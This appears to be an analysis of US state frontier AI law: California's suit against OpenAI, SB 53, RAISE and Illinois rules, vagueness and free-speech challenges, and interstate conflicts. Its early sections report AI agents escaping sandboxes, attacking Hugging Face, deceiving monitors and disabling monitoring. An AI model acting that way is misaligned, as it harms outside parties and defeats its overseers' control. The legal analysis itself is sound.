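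The state has answers to both arguments. It alleges several attacks on different kinds of victims, which it says show a continuing threat to any computer connected to the internet. The California Attorney General's Office also said in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". People already bear that cost, even if no agent ever attacks them. It is hard to predict whether a court will treat spending on cybersecurity as an interference with the public, especially since organisations also have to defend themselves against human hackers.

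If the claim succeeds, the judge could decide how OpenAI must contain and monitor its experimental models. An order might require the company to keep models with strong hacking skills off any network connected to the internet, or to have staff watch tests of those models as they run. SB 53 leaves these choices to developers. A lawsuit under a nineteenth-century nuisance provision could therefore produce a stricter safety rule than the statute California wrote for frontier AI, though the rule would bind only OpenAI.

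### Whether SB 53 covered the attack

Neither the complaint's caption nor its opening paragraphs, which summarise the state's case, mention SB 53. This suggests that Bonta is not seeking the penalties SB 53 provides, because a plaintiff would normally list a claim for them in the caption. SB 53 may still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful practices covers violations of other statutes, and a caption need not list every statute that such a claim relies on.

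The attack fits the statute's definition of a critical safety incident poorly:

| Reportable event under SB 53 | What is publicly known | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or injury results | Agents broke into a company that hosts models, but there is no known injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded OpenAI's control, but no known harm comes near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | No |
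| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury | The state alleges more than 80 losses of control, but there is no known injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The state alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive monitors, but it is unclear whether they did so in the July attack | Doubtful |

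Only the fourth category might apply. An agent that escapes through a software flaw has defeated a control, but it has not necessarily deceived anybody. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed the signs of escape is slight evidence against deception, since a company can overlook activity that nobody has hidden. The state would have a much stronger argument if it had records of the agents falsifying logs or disguising their actions. It would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, though hundreds of agents attacking an outside company without human direction seem like fair evidence of that risk.

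California officials at first said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published on 9 September. In August, Constantin had cited Politico as reporting, similarly, that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Both articles came out before OpenAI disclosed in October that its internal agents could disable monitoring. That behaviour sounds closer to the fourth category, so the state's early reading of the July attack may not extend to it. OpenAI may have sent Cal OES a report about it, but the public would not know, because incident reports are confidential.

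Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake. The European Union's AI Act appears to be broader. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act, although similar incidents in future may not be. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so a repeat of the attack in 2027 would raise the same doubts in all three states.

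Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke "its own internal policies," which also resembles a breach of SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. That requirement covers models used only inside the company and applies even if nobody was hurt.

The state would first have to find a promise that OpenAI had broken. "Internal policies" could mean security procedures that the company never published, and breaching those would not violate SB 53 unless its framework also promised to follow them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits it to "appropriate" safeguards, a commitment that is hard to enforce. The *Preparedness Framework* is more specific, but the state would face the same disagreements about wording that arose over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI could also argue that running a model in a sandbox is testing, not the "large-scale internal deployment" to which some of its promises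 apply.

SB 53's ban on false statements might fit better, because OpenAI's assurances about sandboxes and monitoring could easily count as statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. But the state would have to connect them to catastrophic harm, and OpenAI could defend any statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. Bonta can use the same assurances under the Unfair Competition Law without either difficulty.

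### Why the state may have chosen older laws

Bonta's reasons for leaving SB 53 out of the caption can only be inferred, and the best clue is the relief he seeks. He wants a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models, but SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money. Both laws he chose allow court orders, and one also lets him seek OpenAI's profits. An official with those aims would have reason to prefer these two laws even if OpenAI had clearly violated SB 53.

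The attack's weak fit with the incident definition is probably another reason. The state had already said that the attack fell short of the reporting threshold, so it would have had to explain why it had changed its position if it claimed that OpenAI should have reported the attack.

The size of the penalties explains less than it seems to. If the state could prove that each of the 80 losses of control broke OpenAI's framework, the maximum penalty would be $80 million under SB 53 and $200,000 under the Unfair Competition Law. The maximum under the older law would be higher only if the court counted each person OpenAI had misled as a separate violation and found more than 32,000 of them. OpenAI has many more customers than that, but the state would have to persuade the judge to count violations that way.

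Bonta's office may also have sued under a general statute instead of SB 53 partly out of habit. In January 2025, months before SB 53 passed, the office published an advisory saying that it planned to apply existing laws to AI. MLex, a legal news service, reported that these included the Unfair Competition Law, the state's antitrust statute, and a privacy law from 1967. The office's lawyers know how courts read the Unfair Competition Law. No court has yet interpreted SB 53, so a suit under it would have required them to argue about what the statute means as well as what OpenAI did. A suit under a general statute also gives opponents of state AI laws less to attack.

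The caption does not prevent the state from using SB 53 later. If OpenAI's records show that its agents deceived the company, or that the company broke a published promise, the state could ask to amend its complaint. If the general one-year limit on suits for penalties applies, the state would have until about July 2027 to add claims based on the attack itself.

OpenAI might try to use SB 53 as a defence, but the argument looks weak. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), California's Supreme Court held that judges may not use the Unfair Competition Law to punish conduct that the legislature has permitted. OpenAI could argue that legislators considered loss of control, decided to regulate it only when somebody is hurt, and left the security of tests to developers. However, the court also said that another law must actually bar the claim or clearly permit the conduct,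 and SB 53 nowhere permits a developer to let its models attack other companies. SB 53 also has a clause preserving rights and remedies under existing law, which further weakens the argument.

### Florida and the other states

Bonta is a Democrat. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier, a Republican, had sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, seven weeks before the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. His case concerns ChatGPT and its users. He alleges that OpenAI put speed and profit ahead of safety, ignored warnings from experts inside and outside the company, and assured users that a harmful product was safe, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*. The alleged harms include self-harm, violence, and the collection of children's data without meaningful parental oversight.

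The facts of Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI have little in common with a sandbox escape, but the legal approach is very similar to California's. The Florida Attorney General's Office relies on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's general consumer protection law, and asks the court to abate a public nuisance. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counts ten claims, including negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's maximum under the Unfair Competition Law, plus damages and the surrender of profits.

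Uthmeier also went further than Bonta in naming defendants. He sued five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom he wants to hold personally liable. The orders he requests include one barring OpenAI from collecting and processing minors' data without notice, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a summary by a privacy advocacy group.

At least eight states were already suing OpenAI when California filed its case. According to Boone, those states accuse ChatGPT of hurting children and deceiving adults, including by giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging paranoia. OpenAI said in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

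Other attorneys general responded to the Hugging Face attack itself. Dave Sunday, the Republican attorney general of Pennsylvania, joined a coalition that wrote to OpenAI to demand transparency. According to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition said the company may have violated state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. Such a letter does not compel an answer, but a company that ignores it may receive subpoenas from several states at once.

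Neither Florida nor Pennsylvania has a frontier AI law, so their attorneys general could use only general statutes. Bonta had a statute written for frontier developers but also listed two general ones in his caption. Attorneys general in other states could bring much the same case under their own consumer protection and nuisance laws without waiting for a law like SB 53.

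## Whether the rules are too vague

No court has yet interpreted any of the three frontier AI laws, so developers and officials have to work out for themselves what words such as "material" and "substantially modified" cover. When critics call such wording vague, they may mean any of three things:

- The term has unclear borders. Retraining a model until it can run cyberattacks substantially modifies it, and correcting its spelling does not, but many updates fall somewhere in between.
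- The term is broad but clear. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers interviews and blog posts as well as official documents. A company may think this goes too far, but it knows that the ban applies.
- The term gives officials no standard. In *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971), the US Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a pavement and annoy passers-by. The police could have used it against almost any group they disliked.

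Nearly every law is unclear in some cases, and courts settle those one at a time. Legislators can narrow a law that is too broad. A law that sets no standard is a more serious problem, because even after reading it carefully, a company cannot know how to comply and a judge cannot determine whether it did.

### A retailer that fine-tunes someone else's model

Many companies take an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download, and fine-tune it by training it further on their own data. Curl (2025) asks in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* whether such a company must count the computing power the original developer used. Curl, a Harvard law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general on technology, gives the example of Airbnb, which heavily uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. If Airbnb fine-tuned one for customer service, it might technically become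 a frontier developer.

Suppose that Dogwood Stores, an invented retailer with $8 billion in yearly revenue, downloads a model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). The original developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each parameter and each token:

- Original training: 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.
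- Dogwood's fine-tuning on a billion tokens of customer conversations: 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 3 × 10^21 operations.

Dogwood's status depends on which of these numbers counts:

| Rule | Operations counted | Is Dogwood a large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Count all training that went into the model | 1.20003 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Count only Dogwood's own training | 3 × 10^21, or 0.003% of the threshold | No |
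| Count fine-tuning only above a minimum of 3 × 10^25, as in SB 1047 | 3 × 10^21, a ten-thousandth of the minimum | No |

The statutes count the original training run and any fine-tuning that the developer applies to an earlier model. They do not require the same company to have done both, and Curl thinks the text seems to favour counting everything. Dogwood could answer that a frontier developer is someone who "trained" a frontier model, and that it only adapted a model someone else had trained. Davis Wright Tremaine advise clients that the amended RAISE Act does not cover companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models, but fine-tuning goes further than any of these.

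Legislators could have borrowed a minimum for fine-tuning from SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed. According to a California Assembly analysis, one version of that bill treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning itself used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 has no such minimum. Legislators may have wanted to count even the smallest change, or they may never have expected anyone to apply the law to a retailer.

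If the larger number counts, Dogwood has all the duties of a large frontier developer, from publishing a framework to paying for the Illinois audit. Dogwood might not be able to work out whether it has these duties because, as Curl points out, Alibaba did not disclose how much computing power it used to train Qwen. Without that figure, neither Alibaba's customers nor officials can calculate the total.

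Counting only a company's own training creates a different problem. Suppose the original developer had stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, and Dogwood had added 2 × 10^24. Training the finished model would have taken 1.01 × 10^26 operations, but neither company would be a frontier developer. Curl worries that businesses such as Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, could offer products close to the frontier with little oversight.

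A court would probably not apply SB 53 to Dogwood in the first example. Judges must read the law liberally to achieve its purposes, and it would hardly serve those purposes to make a retailer write a plan for biological weapons risks because it did training equal to 0.003% of the threshold. The second example is harder because Dogwood's own training pushes the model over the threshold. Curl suggests counting all the training but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. In California only the legislature could adopt that change, while New York's DIGIT might be able to do something similar by rule.

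### Distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can come close to the teacher's abilities with far less training. Suppose Alder Labs uses its model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations to teach a student whose own training takes 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold.

As the law is written, the teacher's total does not count toward the student's. The count covers training the student and any changes to an earlier model, and Alder has not changed the teacher. An official might argue that running the teacher to generate practice material is part of training the student. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so generating a trillion tokens with a trillion-parameter teacher would add 2 × 10^24 operations, and the student's total would still be only 2.2 × 10^25.

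The rule is therefore fairly clear, and the main complaint is that it covers too little. Alder would not have to publish a transparency report for a student model almost as capable as its teacher, although the teacher would still make Alder a large frontier developer. The first version of New York's RAISE Act closed this gap. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the distillation. Curl favours counting the teacher's computation but concedes that officials would find it hard to trace.

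A student model would raise a question of interpretation if Alder made it by deleting half of the teacher's parameters and retraining the rest. It would look more like a modified version of the teacher than a new model, so the teacher's total would probably count.

### When a model is "substantially modified"

Under SB 53, a developer must issue a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, a phrase that Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes from the law. None of the three laws defines the phrase. Large developers have to set out their own criteria in their frameworks, and JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises companies to define it in internal policy.

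Alder has a clear rule only because it wrote the rule itself. Suppose its framework treats a model as substantially modified only if further training uses more than 10% of the original computation. Alder then uses 2% to teach the model to find flaws in software, and the model becomes much better at cyberattacks. Under Alder's criterion, no new report is due. An official could argue that the statute's words have a minimum meaning that a company's definition cannot override.

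Another California law, AB 2013, may indicate the minimum. It requires developers to describe their training data, and *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that it treats an update as substantial when it materially changes what a system does or how well it performs. Alder's update would meet that test. But AB 2013 was already law when legislators wrote SB 53, and they did not copy its definition.

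*More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control, raises a further question, "modified by whom?" The duty falls on a frontier developer that deploys the modified version. If Dogwood adapts an open-weight model and offers it to shoppers, the original developer should not have to report on that version, because it did not deploy it. Dogwood would have to report only if it were a frontier developer, which depends on how the law counts computation.

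Incident reports may work differently. When Governor Hochul signed the first RAISE text, she wrote that developers could describe the limits of their knowledge when reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated company had modified. She evidently expected that the original developer might sometimes have to report such incidents.

### When a risk is "material"

A catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material". The statutes set a minimum size for the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but they do not specify how likely the harm must be.

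Courts have dealt with a similar problem in securities law. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether a possible merger is material to investors depends on both its probability and its magnitude. On that approach, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a million deaths, or 1,000 expected deaths a year, would surely be material, while a one-in-a-million chance of 60 deaths would not. Many real risks will fall between these, and nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe with much confidence, so two careful companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

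In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against California over a similar word in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. The case concerned a child-safety law that barred online businesses from using a child's data in ways "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. The court found that the phrase was probably too vague because it might cover anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep or hurt feelings. A business with millions of young users could also be liable because of one child's reaction.

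A challenger to SB 53 would certainly cite this ruling, but the child-safety law left the kind of harm open. SB 53 defines the harm with numbers and a list of ways it could occur, leaving only the probability unclear. California would still have to be careful about borrowing the securities test to clarify that probability. In the child-safety case, the state argued that "best interests of children" had a settled meaning in family law. The Ninth Circuit replied that family judges apply that standard to one child with a full record, which gives a business little help when it designs a product for all children.

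### What New York changed

Hochul's complaint that the first RAISE text imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" combined two objections, one to its breadth and one to its unclear terms. Comparing it with the amended text shows that legislators made some terms clearer, narrowed others, and introduced new uncertainties:

| Subject | First text | Amended text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
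| Companies with the heaviest duties | Spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Revenue over $500 million | Easier to check from company accounts |
| Distilled models | Covered after $5 million of spending on distillation | No separate rule | Narrower |
| Harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in one incident and through listed routes | Clearer, with a lower threshold for deaths and injuries |
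| Reportable events | Included events that demonstrably increased the risk of such harm | Four defined kinds of incident | Clearer and mostly narrower |
| Safety document | "Reasonable" protections and plans to reduce risk | Ten subjects, described "in detail" | Clearer about subjects, unclear about the amount of detail |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release | The hardest judgement disappears |

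The last change did the most to meet the governor's objection. An official applying the ban would have had to decide how much risk of mass death is reasonable, with no numerical threshold or procedure to guide them. Under the amended text, the developer makes that judgement, and the state checks whether the developer followed its own process.

The amended text is clearer in some places but less clear on distilled models. The earlier test of $5 million in spending was definite, even if companies could argue about which costs to include. The phrase "substantially modified" leaves more room for dispute, though DIGIT could settle such disputes by rule without waiting for a lawsuit.

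### The constitutional test

A state may not take anyone's liberty or property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court has long held that this rules out laws that are too vague, a doctrine called void for vagueness. In *NetChoice*, the Ninth Circuit repeated the Supreme Court's rule that a law can be struck down if it fails to give people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable chance to understand what it forbids, or if it authorises or encourages arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement.

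The Constitution requires more precision in some kinds of law than in others. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), an Illinois village required shops to get a licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance, reasoning that economic regulation can be less precise because businesses have reason to read the law before they act and can often ask officials what it means. It also said that courts should tolerate more imprecision when the penalties are civil, since violators face fines rather than prison.

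Courts demand more precision when a law affects speech, because people who are unsure what they may say tend to keep quiet. The Federal Communications Commission had found that broadcasters broke its indecency rules by airing brief swearing and nudity. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set those findings aside because the commission had changed its policy only after the broadcasts. An attorney general could make the same mistake with SB 53. California officials first said that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold. If the state later sought to penalize OpenAI for not reporting it, the company could argue that it had no fair notice of the new reading.

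Courts may not always tolerate more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in criminal laws. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing only for himself, argued that civil penalties can be as harsh as criminal ones and that people who face them deserve the same notice.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that someone whose conduct is clearly covered by a law cannot challenge that law on the ground that it is vague for others. Alder is plainly a large frontier developer, so it could not rely on Dogwood's uncertainty about fine-tuning.

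### The vagueness argument against SB 53

A developer that asked a court to strike down SB 53 as vague would need to establish four premises, and each has a reply.

1. *SB 53 penalises companies under terms it does not define.* This is true of "material", "substantially modified" and the "severity" that determines the size of a penalty. But statutes use undefined words all the time, and SB 53 does define the terms on which most of its duties depend, including catastrophic risk and critical safety incident.

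2. *A careful developer cannot tell what those terms require.* For most duties it can. Alder knows that it must publish a framework on ten subjects and follow it, and if a promise in the framework is unclear, Alder wrote it. The premise is strongest for incident reports, because a developer has only days to judge whether a model's deception showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

3. *The attorney general can therefore enforce the law without a standard.* Attorneys general choose whom to sue under almost every statute. The doctrine is concerned with something else, whether the text gives officials and judges a way to tell a violation from lawful conduct. A missing framework or a skipped safety test is easy to identify. A judgement about whether a risk was material gives officials more room, though a judge would review it.

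4. *SB 53 regulates speech, so a court should apply the stricter test.* The duties to publish and the ban on false statements do affect speech, but the duties to follow a framework and report incidents mainly concern conduct. The ban's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith also protects honest mistakes in a grey area.

The fourth premise matters most because under the looser test for economic regulation, the challenge would very probably fail, at least for developers as large as Alder. Even under the stricter test, a court that found one term too vague would not necessarily strike down the whole law. In *NetChoice*, the Ninth Circuit kept five clauses of the child-safety law blocked but lifted the lower court's order against the other provisions at issue in the appeal.

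### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The closest test of these arguments is a lawsuit over AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026, that law has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train any generative AI that Californians can use. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as the sources of the data and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Attorney General Bonta in federal court on 29 December 2025 and published a limited summary the next day, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets without payment, forces it to speak, and is too vague.

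xAI objected in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that AB 2013 does not define "dataset", which could mean one website's collection or all public information on the internet. The company said it could not tell whether a summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". The law's list of 12 topics is not exhaustive, so a summary that covers them all might still not be enough. The law also refers in one place to data used to train a model and in another to data used in its "development", which xAI considers a much larger category.

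Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the reasoning. Bernal observed that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. He thought the list of topics made "high-level summary" clear enough, even though the list was incomplete. xAI also asked whether developers had to describe systems they license from others, but Bernal declined to decide because xAI had not alleged that it had any. He said further evidence could change the outcome on vagueness.

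The ruling helps SB 53, though it comes from one trial judge at an early stage of the case. SB 53's ten framework subjects, like AB 2013's topics, specify what a company must write about but not how much. If one list gives fair notice, the other probably does too. Bernal's answer on licensed systems also suggests that the challenge over computing totals would have to come from a company that has fine-tuned a model, as Dogwood has.

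Dogwood might be able to sue before it is penalized. California argued that xAI had no right to sue yet, PPC Land reports, but Bernal found a credible threat of enforcement, partly because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against xAI. A developer that published a thin framework could argue that it faces the same threat under SB 53 if the state would not rule out enforcement against it.

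### Whether the state can compel the disclosures

xAI's speech argument may be more dangerous to SB 53 than its vagueness argument. The First Amendment protects a decision not to speak, even about plain facts. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts apply when a state compels speech:

| Test | When a law passes | Usual result |
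|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny, the starting point for compelled speech | It is narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest | The law rarely survives |
| *Central Hudson*, for commercial speech | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The law may survive |
| *Zauderer*, for some compelled commercial speech | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome | The law usually survives |

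Bernal treated the training-data summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. He applied *Central Hudson*, since the Supreme Court has seldom used the more lenient test outside cases about misleading advertising. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point but had not shown that it was likely to win.

Evidence about whether disclosure works could therefore affect the result. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) argues that AB 2013 requires too little information to achieve some of its supporters' aims. For example, a general statement that a dataset contains personal information does not let people check whether it contains theirs. The researchers want more effective disclosure, but a company could use this finding to argue that the law does not directly advance the state's interest.

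xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, Popular AI reports. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, but the judges may still choose which speech test applies. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page about the free-speech organisation's brief in the case, argues for a relaxed test where a law helps accurate information about products to circulate.

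### X Corp. v. Bonta and reports about risk

The Ninth Circuit has already rejected one California reporting law. It required social media companies to report how they handled six categories of content that the state had chosen, and X Corp., which runs the platform X, sued. In 2024 the court held that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, according to Midpage's summary of *X Corp. v. Bonta*. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, the judges suggested that a state could make companies disclose their existing policies, but this law went further by making them take positions on politically charged subjects such as hate speech and misinformation.

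Under SB 53, the state also chooses the subjects and the company explains its approach to them. A developer with no policy on the risks of using its models internally, for example, has to create one. But the subjects are weapons, cyberattacks and control over software, and the law does not make a company explain which opinions it allows people to express.

Another 2024 ruling may be closer to SB 53. In an earlier round of the *NetChoice* case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that businesses assess and reduce the risks their services posed to children, including risks from harmful content. The court objected to making companies give opinions about what might harm a child. SB 53 likewise requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. California could reply that the harm in the earlier case came from what children read and watched, whereas a model that attacks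 a power station does damage without persuading anyone.

These precedents do not threaten all of SB 53 equally:

| Duty under SB 53 | What the company has to disclose | Closest precedent | Likely exposure to a speech challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic part of the transparency report | Facts such as release date and languages | The AB 2013 ruling | Low |
| Frontier AI framework | Its own policy on subjects the state chose | *X Corp. v. Bonta* | Moderate |
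| Summaries of risk assessments | Its judgement about possible catastrophes | The 2024 *NetChoice* ruling | Highest |
| Incident reports to Cal OES | Mostly facts, in confidence | None close | Low |

The risk summaries are also less closely tied to commerce than training data is. A hospital choosing a model may want to know whether the model could escape its developer's control. But most of the people a biological weapon might kill are not customers, and SB 53's main purpose is to protect the public. That purpose might persuade a court that the state's interest is compelling, but it might also make the disclosures harder to classify as commercial speech.

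Challengers could also argue that catastrophic AI risk is too controversial for the lenient test to apply. Courts have blocked cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger. California's best answer is probably that those warnings made companies repeat the state's view, while SB 53 lets a developer publish its own assessment, even if it concludes that its model poses no catastrophic risk.

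The ban on false statements raises a separate question because it restricts speech instead of compelling it. States may punish misleading advertising, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that the First Amendment protects some lies, including a man's false claim to have won a military medal. It would give little protection to a developer that falsely told customers it had tested a model, but much more to an executive who said in a political debate that fears of AI catastrophe are exaggerated, which would usually be an opinion that nobody could prove false.

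### Whether anyone has challenged SB 53

Reporting on the xAI case through November 2026 does not mention any lawsuit against SB 53. xAI did not challenge SB 53 in its suit over AB 2013. The company's motion even cites a frontier AI framework it published on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect.

Developers have less reason to attack SB 53 than AB 2013. They can redact trade secrets from their frameworks, whereas xAI complains that AB 2013 gives it no way to keep information confidential. The largest companies had also been publishing safety policies before SB 53 required them. The damage to a developer's reputation from suing over a safety law could outweigh the cost of complying, and a developer could instead raise the same constitutional arguments in its defence if it faced a penalty.

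xAI may weaken SB 53 without challenging it. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad First Amendment ruling for the company, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act. A ruling that AB 2013 was vague or took trade secrets would pose less of a threat to them. A supporter of the laws quoted in the article thought that xAI would probably lose. A Ninth Circuit decision would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois in any case, though judges there might find its reasoning persuasive.

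If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, the ruling would also weaken other parts of SB 53. The state could hardly penalise a developer for breaking a published safety plan if it could not require the developer to publish one. Incident reports and whistleblower protection could continue, but the attorney general would lose the main way to hold a company to its promises before anyone is hurt.

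## Whether the states' rules conflict

Two states' rules can differ without conflicting. If one state required mudguards within 25 centimetres of the road and another within 30, a driver could obey both by following the stricter rule. In the 1950s, however, Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, so no truck could legally drive through both states without stopping to change them. The US Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959).

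Developers can handle many differences between the frontier AI laws by following the strictest state's rule. Other differences require separate work in each state, such as sending the same report to several offices. A true conflict would exist only if obeying one state's law meant breaking another's.

### The three laws compared

These are the main differences for a large frontier developer such as Alder Labs from 2028, when the last Illinois duties begin:

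| Subject | California | New York | Illinois | How to obey all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail" how it "handles" them | Same as California | Follow New York |
| Risk summaries in transparency reports | Any format | Any format | Machine-readable | Follow Illinois |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Follow the shortest deadline |
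| Outside audit | None | None | Every year | Follow Illinois |
| Employees who report dangers | Protection | No rules in the act | Protection, with one more office they may contact | Adopt one policy that meets both sets of rules |
| Recipients of incident reports | Cal OES | DIGIT | Emergency agency and attorney general | Separate work |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year | Separate work |
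| Duties that a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Potentially the whole act | Separate work |

None of these differences is a true conflict, in which one state requires something that another forbids. The main reason is that the laws mostly require developers to do things and forbid very little. They forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also forbid developers to punish or silence employees who report dangers, and New York and Illinois forbid them to operate a frontier model without registering.

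The states' rules come closest to conflicting over incident reports. Alder has only 72 hours to report to New York, so it may get some facts wrong, and California bans materially misleading statements. But California exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and all three states let Alder amend its report.

A future law in another state could create a real conflict by forbidding Alder to publish something its framework must include. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers redact their documents to comply with "any federal or state law", which seems to cover the laws of other states. The Illinois act's version of this provision may cover only Illinois law, because the act elsewhere uses capitalized "State" to mean Illinois.

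The separate work is mostly paperwork. Over two years, Alder would register once in New York and twice in Illinois. It would also write eight quarterly summaries of the risks from its internal use of models and send each one to three offices, which could all receive the same text.

### The patchwork argument

Critics often call state AI laws a patchwork. They argue that states keep passing AI laws, that these laws differ, that the differences are costly for companies, and that the cost slows useful work. *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*, an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, makes this argument plainly and warns against managing AI through "fifty different frameworks".

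#### Whether state laws are multiplying

State AI laws are growing in number, if every kind of AI law counts. The Stanford Review reports that legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and that about 11% became law, or at least 110 new laws. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, describes further growth and interest from both parties. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies.

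Only two of the 2025 laws, SB 53 and the first RAISE text, set comprehensive rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Most state legislators were dealing with more visible problems, such as faked images and consumer protection, and their laws often apply to different companies. For example, Colorado's SB 205, passed in 2024, concerns discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. A law like that could affect Cedar Bank, but Cedar has no duties under the three frontier laws, so merging them into one would not save it any work.

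Laws on frontier AI are also spreading, but slowly. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, reports that Connecticut has copied California's protections for employees, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. Cities could add rules too. California's SB 53 blocks any local rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois allows only the state to regulate frontier models. New York's law does not address local rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, so New York City might be able to pass its own.

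#### Whether the laws diverge

The frontier laws have grown more alike. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it. New York then replaced its text with one close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the state also cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The Daily Herald reported that Illinois modelled its bill on the other two. All three laws use the same thresholds, the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, and the same ten framework subjects.

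New York's drafters seem to have introduced a citation error by copying California's SB 53 too closely. SB 53 exempts summaries of internal risks from public records requests by citing the section that requires them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts that requirement in the next section but keeps the old citation. A court would probably treat this as a slip and still keep the summaries confidential.

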